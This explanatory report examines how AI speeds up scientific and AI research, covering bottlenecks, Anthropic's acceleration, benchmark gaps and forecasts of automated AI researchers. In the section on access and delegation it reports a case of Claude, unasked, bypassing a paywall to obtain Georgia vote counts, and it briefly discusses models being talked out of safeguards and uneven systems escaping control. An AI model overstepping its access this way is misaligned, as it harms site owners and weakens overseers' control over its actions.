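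To test whether a conclusion depends on the data, the team can shuffle the outcomes between patients in a copy of the exploration records and give that copy to a second agent. No blood test should predict kidney failure in the shuffled copy. If the agent reports the same marker as before, its conclusion probably came from what it had read about the marker. If a predictor scores well on new patients whose outcomes the team has also shuffled, the scoring is faulty. Replacing the markers' names with codes is another easy test.

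When a result contradicts the expected answer, a second person should redo the calculation without seeing either one. That person can also redo a few randomly chosen calculations whose results matched the expected answer.

The team should also test its reviewers. It can mix 20 results it knows are wrong into the pile, without telling the reviewers which ones. If they pass three of the 20, their *f* is roughly 15%. Suppose one in ten of the agent's candidates is right and the reviewers pass 95% of those. By the formula at the start, about 41% of what they approve will be right, so the team should put the approved results through another kind of test before anyone relies on them.

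## Planning research around the slow steps

Checking results takes people's time, and a faster model doesn't reduce that time. Most projects also have steps that no model can speed up, such as recruiting patients or waiting for cells to grow. A laboratory that knows how long these steps take can estimate what it will gain from AI before it changes anything.

### How much faster a project can get

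Suppose a model does a share *f* of a project's work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors, also applies to research. If a model makes half the work in a one-year project ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, which makes it 1.8 times faster. Even if the model did its half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast.

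| Share of the work the model speeds up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If a model already does its part of a project ten times faster, more speed adds little unless the model also helps with other steps. When that part is 50% of the work, going from ten to 100 times faster raises the project's overall speed-up from 1.8 to 2.0 times. Extending the tenfold gain to 80% of the work raises it from 1.8 to 3.6 times.

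The share refers to time, so counting tasks can mislead. A model might take over nine of a project's ten tasks, but if the tenth is growing the cells and takes half the project's time, the project can still go at most twice as fast.

Suppose the hospital team studying kidney failure wants to test a blood marker that the hospital doesn't yet measure. The team needs 6 weeks to design the study, 4 for ethical approval, 26 to recruit and test patients, 10 for the analysis and 6 to write the paper, 52 weeks in all. A model that makes the design, analysis and writing ten times faster cuts those 22 weeks to 2.2. The project then takes 32.2 weeks, which is 1.6 times faster. Recruiting and testing patients still takes 26 weeks, which is now 81% of the project instead of half.

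The estimate assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the team already writes its analysis code while patients are enrolling, faster coding won't finish the project sooner.

### When one bad step spoils the result

The formula also assumes that the AI model does its share of the work as well as people did. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model that deals with quality instead of speed. He called it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The qualities of the steps multiply, so one poor step can ruin the work of all the others.

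*On Jaggedness* (2026) applies the O-ring model to AI with uneven abilities. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI model does four of them better than people but is bad at the fifth.

| Who does the work | Success on each of steps 1 to 4 | Success on step 5 | Success of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 30% | 24% |
| People alone | 80% | 80% | 33% |
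| Model for steps 1 to 4, people for step 5 | 95% | 80% | 65% |

The model's average success rate over the five steps is 82%, slightly above the people's 80%, but it completes fewer projects. Doubling its success rate on the fifth step would double the number of projects it completes, while making it perfect at one of the other steps would add only about 5%.

The right model depends on what happens to mistakes. If a check catches a mistake at once, the step can be repeated, and the mistake only causes a delay. A step that succeeds 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average, which takes a few minutes if each attempt takes one minute, but nearly seven weeks if each takes two weeks. The speed-up formula covers this case, as long as the estimate of *k* includes the repeats.

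If nobody catches the mistake, it carries through to the end, and the O-ring model fits better. The agent in the shadow evaluations made this kind of mistake when it rejected six approaches within 14 hours. Its later work on the paper could not make up for an idea it had wrongly dropped.

Most projects have both kinds of steps, and a good check turns the second kind into the first. The O-ring model is also too strict for some steps. For example, a thin literature review weakens a paper but doesn't make its measurements wrong.

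### What scientists say has become slow

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects across the sciences. They combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures.

According to the paper, Google and Google DeepMind carried out the research with MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fifteen of the 18 authors list a Google affiliation. Google sells Gemini, so it has an interest in large reported benefits, though several findings are unflattering.

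By their own estimates, which nobody timed, the researchers saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, doing the same work in 38 is a speed-up of 1.18. The formula gives that result if AI makes about 17% of the work ten times faster, although other combinations of share and speed fit equally well.

Among people who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, according to Codreanu in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them checking keeps 5.25 hours, and the speed-up falls to 1.13.

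About 44% of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The formula predicts this shift even if experiments take the same time as before, as recruitment did in the hospital example. And 41%, a group that may overlap with the first, reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

The survey can't show how much AI contributed to the growing backlogs, since a laboratory that had lost a technician would also report one. Hall also notes that the researchers surveyed came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

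A larger backlog of untested ideas doesn't mean more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten testable ideas a month and can test four, so its backlog grows by six. With a model's help it comes up with 30 a month, and the backlog grows by 26. If one idea in ten is right and the laboratory picks at random, it makes one discovery every two and a half months on average in both cases. It would do better only if it tested more ideas or chose better ones.

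In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu says the study didn't examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses, but he suspects that many are worth considering. He is optimistic that AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. However, the evidence on models' scientific taste is mixed, and in the largest survey the models' ratings agreed poorly with scientists' ratings.

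A laboratory can rank its ideas by estimating three numbers for each: the chance that it is right, its value if right, and how many weeks the test would take. An easy idea with a 30% chance, a value of 10 and a one-week test has an expected value of 3 per week of testing. A bold one with a 5% chance, a value of 500 and a five-week test has an expected value of 5 per week, so it should go first. The numbers will be rough, but writing them down makes it harder to fill the schedule with safe ideas just because they are quick to test.

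About half of the researchers in the survey reported that temptation, saying AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most said it had also given them broader agendas and more insights from other fields.

The slow step also differs between fields. Researchers in computational fields can often test an idea on a computer, though they still need computing time and good data. In biology, checking a predicted protein function means making the protein and testing it in a living system. This lab work explains why researchers in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

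### Code and progress at Anthropic

AI research should gain more than biology, because most of its experiments run on computers. Morris and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that engineering was the main bottleneck in machine-learning research, and models are strongest at programming. They argue that the gain from an uneven model depends on whether its strengths match the bottlenecks in the research.

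Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level. A month later, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate, which is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. To reach the estimate, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

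The two figures are so far apart because the first counts what engineers and their agents produce, including code that nobody would have bothered to write when it took a person a day, while the second measures how fast the finished models improve. To turn that output into better models, researchers must also decide what to try, wait for experiments and training runs, and work out what the results mean.

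Both figures could be true, because a very large gain in one step can produce only a modest gain overall. By the speed-up formula, if 48% of the work had become 45 times faster and the rest had not changed, the whole would be 1.9 times faster. This is only a rough illustration, since nobody has shown that Anthropic's work divides this way, and producing 45 times as much code is not the same as coding 45 times faster.

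The 1.9 figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses give values between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models could still argue for a single jump followed by the old pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. All the scores come from well-specified tasks, so they may not reflect progress in less defined work.

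Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to Bot Mutiny, it removed important evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible commercial reason, but the redactions leave outsiders without the facts they need to identify the slow steps. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

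### How far faster researchers can go

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

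Her estimate has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. If only the efficiency is improving faster, it must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding these improvements takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important and assumes that progress grows with √(labour × experiment computing). With the same computing power, making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.
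3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final figure is about ten times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra says much higher or lower values are plausible.

Cotra's square-root rule puts no upper limit on the speed-up. With the same experiments, 100 times as much labour would make progress ten times faster. Under the speed-up formula, progress could at most double if experiments originally took half the time. The results differ because Cotra's rule assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce computing power, such as by designing smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully, while the formula assumes that experiments take a fixed time however clever the researchers become.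 AI research is probably in between, since researchers can shrink many experiments but can learn some things only from large training runs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. He uses a similar rule, in which progress grows with labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers get more done therefore has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for such purchases, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

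METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for research experiments. That argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and public data can't show how much computing power the company bought. The disagreement is also partly about how to assign credit. If AI made the extra experiments worth buying, it deserves some indirect credit for their results.

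Both arguments suggest that once a model has sped up a laboratory's researchers, spending on experiments will probably help more than spending on a faster model. Anthropic can buy more computing power within months, but biologists usually can't buy faster-growing cells.

### Reorganising the work

The speed-up formula treats the division of work as fixed, but a laboratory can change it. *On Jaggedness* makes this point in reply to pessimism about uneven AI. People designed today's jobs before AI existed, and the gains from using it give them a reason to divide those jobs differently.

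In the five-step example, suppose the fourth and fifth steps are part of one job. People then have to do both, because the model is so bad at the fifth, and the project succeeds 55% of the time. Splitting the job lets the model do the fourth step, which raises the success rate to 65%. For instance, choosing which patients to exclude and writing the code that excludes them are often part of one job, but a laboratory can easily split them.

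Reorganising can also shorten the slow steps. Suppose the hospital has frozen blood from earlier patients, and measuring the marker in those samples takes 8 weeks instead of 26.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting new patients | 52 weeks | 32.2 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Using frozen samples | 34 weeks | 14.2 weeks | 2.4 times |

Using the frozen samples saves 18 weeks with or without AI. It also makes the model more useful, because the work the model speeds up now makes up 65% of the project instead of 42%. A team can get a similar effect by measuring 20 markers in each sample instead of one, applying for ethical approval while the design is still under discussion, or using a simulation to discard weak candidates before lab testing.

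How far this can go depends on the field. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that physical automation still covers a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Codreanu expects clinical tests, replication and expert judgement to remain necessary at least in the short and medium term.

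Splitting up work also requires knowing which parts the model does badly. *On Jaggedness* suggests that a model might divide the work itself, passing a task to a person exactly when the person would do it better. Current models are poorly suited to this because they are often at least as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. People aren't reliable at it either, as the 2023 experiment with consultants showed. A laboratory therefore has to base the division on its own tests.

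Some steps wait for a person for good reason. If an agent waits an hour while a researcher looks through the ideas it has rejected, that review may save the project. But nothing is gained when a draft sits for a week because the head of the laboratory is travelling and somebody else could approve it. Before removing a delay, the team should ask what the person does during it that nobody else would do.

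### Access, delegation and budgets

A laboratory should base a model's access and safeguards on its strongest abilities, and decide whether to delegate a job to it based on the weakest ability the job requires. The jaggedness index can't guide either decision, because it doesn't show which abilities are strong or weak.

Morris and colleagues support the first rule on safety grounds, arguing that a single strong ability can cause harm even when a model is weak elsewhere. In what they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend, a system with superhuman skill in a narrow area but little common sense may carry out its instructions without anticipating the consequences. They also describe risks that a score averaged over many abilities would hide. One model might be very persuasive but unreliable on facts, while another might be good at hacking and easy to talk out of its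 safeguards.

They also argue, on the other side, that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control, because it needs people to do the things it can't. This is somewhat reassuring about a model acting alone, but much less so about misuse. The combination that raised the five-step project's success rate from 24% to 65% would work equally well for an attacker who does the one step the model does badly. An attacker can also often try again after a failure, and may need only one success.

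The rule means that an agent's access should depend on what it could do with that access, however modest its assignment. Bot Mutiny lists a case, confirmed by Anthropic, in which Claude was working on an internal statistics project and, without being asked, bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic says Claude reached no individual voter records. A group that thought of the agent as a statistician might not have considered its hacking skills. An agent that makes a laboratory's plots should therefore have a read-only copy of the data and no passwords for the instruments or the network.

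Safeguards also need some margin, because even a developer may not immediately notice when a model becomes more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Morris and colleagues point out that a model may also become more dangerous when its weaknesses disappear, even if its best scores don't change, because complex attacks usually combine several skills.

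A laboratory can use the O-ring model to decide which steps to delegate. Suppose a job has four steps, at which a model succeeds 98%, 97%, 95% and 60% of the time. The average is 87.5%, but if nobody checks the steps along the way, the whole job comes out right only 54% of the time. The laboratory should hand over the first three steps and either keep the fourth or check its result. A weakness matters only if the task requires the missing skill. A model that can't follow a rope through a tangle may still be an excellent choice for cleaning a spreadsheet, though not for tracing nerve fibres in a microscope image.

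The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. An agent that is very good at finding software flaws but bad at judging which systems it has permission to test needs strict limits on access and close supervision. Someone who judged it by its average performance would give it too much access, and someone who judged it only by its failures would think it was harmless.

Testing and review need their own budget, in hours as well as money. If five researchers each save seven hours a week with AI and spend a quarter of that time on checking, the checking takes almost nine hours a week. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. A group that commits all 35 saved hours to new projects will probably skip the checks when a deadline approaches.

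The budget should also limit how much work the agents start. If the group can review ten analyses a week and its agents finish 40, it will have 120 unreviewed analyses after four weeks, and somebody will be tempted to use one. Starting only ten a week leaves the agents idle much of the time, but this does little harm. Similarly, the laboratory can reserve bench time for experiments first, and then ask the model for only as many ideas as it needs to fill that time well.

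## Estimating how long a gap will last

A laboratory that books bench time a year ahead has to guess what models will be able to do by then. It could waste much of a student's training on a job that a new model does well, or stall a project by leaving the job to a new model that still does it poorly. Past gaps offer some guidance. A few closed within months, while others outlasted several generations of models.

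### Two gaps that closed quickly

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, 14 months later, the gap had closed. GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 98%.

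A gap in the strategy video game Slay the Spire closed even faster. To win, a model has to click the right things on a screen and make a long series of linked decisions without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

Those figures are for the base difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%. Someone who needs the difficult version of a skill should follow the scores for that version.

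Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data included a lot about it. To check whether this explained the wins, Epoch tested the models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Familiarity may have helped with the original, but it can't account for all of the progress.

### A board game that models couldn't learn

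Both of those results could come from better training before release. Continual learning is a different ability, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience during use, without a new training run. A student who joins a laboratory gets better at its work within weeks, but a model without this ability starts each day at the same level.

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models improve through repeated play of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is almost entirely card-based, so weak visual perception can't explain poor play. Models played the opening segment 10 or 30 times and could take notes between games. Their scores stayed flat and far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert player had reached.

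Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but they started higher and didn't learn more as they played. They made the same mistakes in game after game. In Earthborne Rangers, attacks remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. The models also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

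Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player. That added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not the whole problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

### What changed by October

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a more direct measure of learning. In some runs, a model plays eight practice games before two scored games, and in others it plays only the two scored games. The learning score is the best score with practice minus the best score without it. In July, it was zero or negative for every model tested. That result was out of date by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting and other leading models gained two to three.

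Frontier models now also score above the median human player on average, and occasionally match the best. Epoch paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. The group was small and its members had varied experience of the game, so the median is only a rough standard.

GPT-6 Astra's first results looked better still. According to Epoch AI's staff page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers, the model got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how strong it was. The best human player had also exploited it, so the strategy was legitimate, but it let the model avoid much of what the game was meant to test. Epoch banned the card and now reports scores without it.

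An outside audit in July suggested that Epoch had made learning harder than it needed to be. Scores also depend heavily on how much text an agent can build up before the scaffold summarises it. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points, or 2.8 objectives, higher with a low limit than with a high one, which is about as much as most leading models now gain from practice. The launch tests already used the low limit, so the limit can't explain the flat scores Epoch reported then.

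Notes are also a limited form of continual learning. They help only if the model writes down the right lesson, keeps it through the summaries and applies it later. The auditors found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch tried 18 games instead of 10 but stopped because the extra practice had little effect, whereas people can need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. The evidence supports planning for agents that improve a little over a week of similar tasks, but not yet for agents that become experts on the job.

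### What separates the gaps

Two properties seem to matter most: whether a program can score the work cheaply, and whether developers want to improve it.

| Weakness | Cheap score? | Strong developer interest? | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | Yes | Closed by September |
| Slay the Spire, base difficulty | Yes | Probably, as practice for computer use | Closed by October |
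| Learning Earthborne Rangers | Yes | Little, in Epoch's view | Partly closed by October |
| Following lines and counting loops (ActiveVision) | Yes | Apparently little | Very wide in July |
| Judgement in open-ended research | No | Yes | Still wide |

A gap can persist even when performance is easy to score. Every game of Earthborne Rangers ends with a score, yet models still failed to improve in July. Epoch thought that focused training could plausibly have helped and that companies hadn't made such games a priority. A gap can also persist when companies have a strong incentive to close it. AI companies would profit greatly from a model with good research judgement, but METR's staff found models worse at tasks requiring judgement than at tasks with checkable answers.

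Slow feedback is the likely reason some gaps last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discuss how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century, which is too long to provide feedback for a training run.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and researchers build benchmarks mostly for things they can score, so the published record probably makes gaps seem to close faster than they usually do. But the pattern gives planners a starting point. A weakness that is easy to score and matters to paying customers could disappear within a year. If it is easy to score but doesn't matter to customers, it may last until somebody takes an interest or models improve generally. A weakness that people can recognise only after years may outlast a three-year grant.

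The breadth of a fix also matters. A patch for the strawberry question doesn't help with the car-wash question. A model that learned reliably from its own work would improve at many tasks that nobody had trained it on, including a laboratory's private procedures. If a weakness comes from the lack of such a general ability, closing the gap on one benchmark is weak evidence of progress on other tasks.

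### Whether language models can invent a theory

Some researchers think one kind of gap will last as long as models learn mainly from text. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that current language models can't propose the basic assumptions, or axioms, of a new physical theory. His example is Einstein's general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

Zahavy uses three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction starts with a rule, such as that copper salts turn a flame green, and predicts that a sample of copper salt will do so. Induction infers the rule from many samples. Abduction starts with a surprising green flame and infers what would explain it, such as copper in the sample. This explanation can be wrong, because boron also turns a flame green. In its most ambitious form, abduction proposes a new rule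 when no known rule explains the observation.

The argument then rules out the other two kinds of inference as the source of general relativity:

1. **Induction needs data that disagree with the old theory.** Newton's theory fitted almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to reduce.
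2. **Deduction needs axioms to start from.** Zahavy accepts that a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory. It might even notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light. But finding the conflict doesn't supply the assumptions that resolve it.
3. **Einstein found the key assumption by imagining a physical experience.** A person falling from a roof feels no gravity. A person in a sealed lift that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.

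Language models have no bodily experience to imagine with, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of this jump. He proposes interactive world models, which simulate an environment that an AI system can act in. The system could then cut the simulated lift's cable and see what happens.

The first two steps are persuasive about general relativity. The third shows how one physicist arrived at the theory, but it doesn't show that this was the only way. Zahavy also supports his view of models' limits with 2024 studies in which models struggled to work out the rules of basic arithmetic, and those results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

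Zahavy's own example of abduction now counts against the broad version of his claim. He says the ARC-AGI puzzles require an abductive leap because the solver has to infer a hidden rule from a handful of examples. Leading models have since nearly solved the third version, in which they explore unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Models can therefore infer some rules that nobody has told them. Zahavy could reply, consistently with his paper, that these puzzles don't involve physical simulation. His claim would then apply only to theories that require such simulation, and it is disputed whether any do.

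### Other accounts of the jump

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) lists several responses to Zahavy. Farmer challenges the claim that abduction needs a body. Saldaña-Ulloa conjectures that the hard part is withdrawing an axiom that everyone accepts, which would be a different obstacle for a model trained on text in which nearly everyone accepts it. Murphy works around the limitation with a program that weighs evidence and prompts the model for a new hypothesis when it needs one.

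*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) emphasizes the consequences of leaving a contradiction unresolved. New axioms appear when those consequences are too serious for a system to leave a result unexplained, while small discrepancies are absorbed by corrections and revised assumptions. The hypothetical planet Vulcan was one such correction. On this account, nothing drives a model to rebuild its theory if a contradiction has no consequences for it. Developers might be able to add such consequences without giving the model any senses.

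These proposals disagree about what is missing, so a claim that the gap is permanent needs more support than a list of past failures. Mathematical proofs of impossibility also need care, because they depend on their assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from Kalai and Vempala's earlier theory of hallucination. Under that theory's original assumptions, a model has essentially no chance of producing a true statement that is absent from its training data. The paper therefore revises the assumptions to include a small frontier of conjectures surrounded by a vast number of falsehoods, and derives a bound on the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations within that frontier.

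That result suggests that models may keep producing false statements even if they make discoveries. If one in five conjectures at the frontier is true and the model can't tell which, it will produce about four false statements for each discovery.

### Whether science needs a community

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, places the obstacle in society rather than the body. His paper *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* begins with BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s. BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations counted as data and which were noise.

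Collins distinguishes closed domains, such as chess, from open ones. In a closed domain, people have agreed on the objects and rules, and a computer can make discoveries that humans lack the speed and endurance to make. He puts protein folding in this group and calls such work "hypernormal" science. In open domains, scientists still argue about what to look for and what would count as a result.

They settle those arguments as a group, and often need new words to do so. Collins thinks human intelligence, like the English language, belongs to groups and not to individual brains. People absorb a group's knowledge by taking part in it. Language models do well because they imitate the language that groups have already produced. The article's introduction concludes that AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery without involvement with practising scientists.

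The distinction predicts that models will succeed at proofs and record curves but make poor decisions about what evidence a study needs, which is roughly what researchers have found. But the boundary can move. Protein folding became a closed problem only after decades of work had produced agreed structures and a way to score predictions. Each time scientists settle a dispute about what counts as a result, they make more of their field accessible to models.

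"Never" is also stronger than Collins's own answer, "Not yet," to whether machines can mimic human intelligence. An agent that spent months in a laboratory's meetings, kept what it learned and heard objections to its terms would at least be a candidate for membership. Today's models can hardly do that because they are so weak at continual learning. If that weakness were fixed, Collins would need another reason why taking part wouldn't work.

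The argument matters less in practice for a research group than it first appears, because the group's scientists already belong to the community. If a model suggests a strange pattern and the scientists manage to describe it in words, the discovery satisfies Collins's condition even though the model couldn't have made it alone.

### What the mathematical results refute

The mathematical results of 2026 show that language models can do more than repeat or rearrange what people have already worked out. No human had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions or solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The unit distance result also contradicted what most specialists expected, so models can go against the dominant opinion in their training text, at least when a proof can settle the matter.

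It doesn't refute Zahavy or Collins. Zahavy had already conceded that models were rapidly mastering deduction, and he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. The mathematicians' axioms were also in place before the models started. Collins expects computers to solve mathematical problems because mathematics is a closed domain with fixed rules.

Proof and invention overlap somewhat. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of induction, deduction or abduction alone explains where new mathematical content comes from. A long proof usually needs new definitions, some of which turn out to matter more than the theorem.

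Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Toby Ord's view that there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel agrees that progress has favoured the most checkable parts of mathematics, but argues that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without being able to do either. His argument is compatible with Daniel Litt's view, given in an interview with Epoch AI, that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time.

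Testing a model that had never read the answer would give better evidence. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests one measure, which is how fast a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A cut-off of 1907 would be a fairer test of Zahavy's claim, because Einstein could use 19th-century geometry and electromagnetism. Success would refute the claim, but failure would be harder to interpret, since a model trained on so little text might fail at much easier things.

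### Forecasts of AI researchers as good as the best people

All these estimates would change if models became good enough at AI research to remove their own weaknesses. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on the system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

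Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They then used several methods to project the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
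| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in productivity per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

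The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods rely on evidence from the same company and extend recent trends. METR's measurements also come from well-specified tasks, while a superhuman researcher would need judgement about badly specified ones. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

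Their record gives some reason to expect delays. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At that pace, a predicted year of progress takes 16 months. Their dates have also moved a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August, and the sharp revision followed in November. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but a date that depends so heavily on one report could move back just as quickly.

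### Could one strength remove the other gaps?

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are already good at, because developers can measure whether a training method works and don't need a theory of why it does.

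The results would then spread beyond AI research, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for writing and images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding. Patel thinks that AI researchers of this kind could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. A model that starts with a narrow strength could thus end up with far fewer gaps.

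Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that somebody has to define a score before anyone can improve it. She thinks most of the work is turning a vague aim, such as good judgement, into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. He adds that the main improvements in training data have come from better filtering and artificial data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

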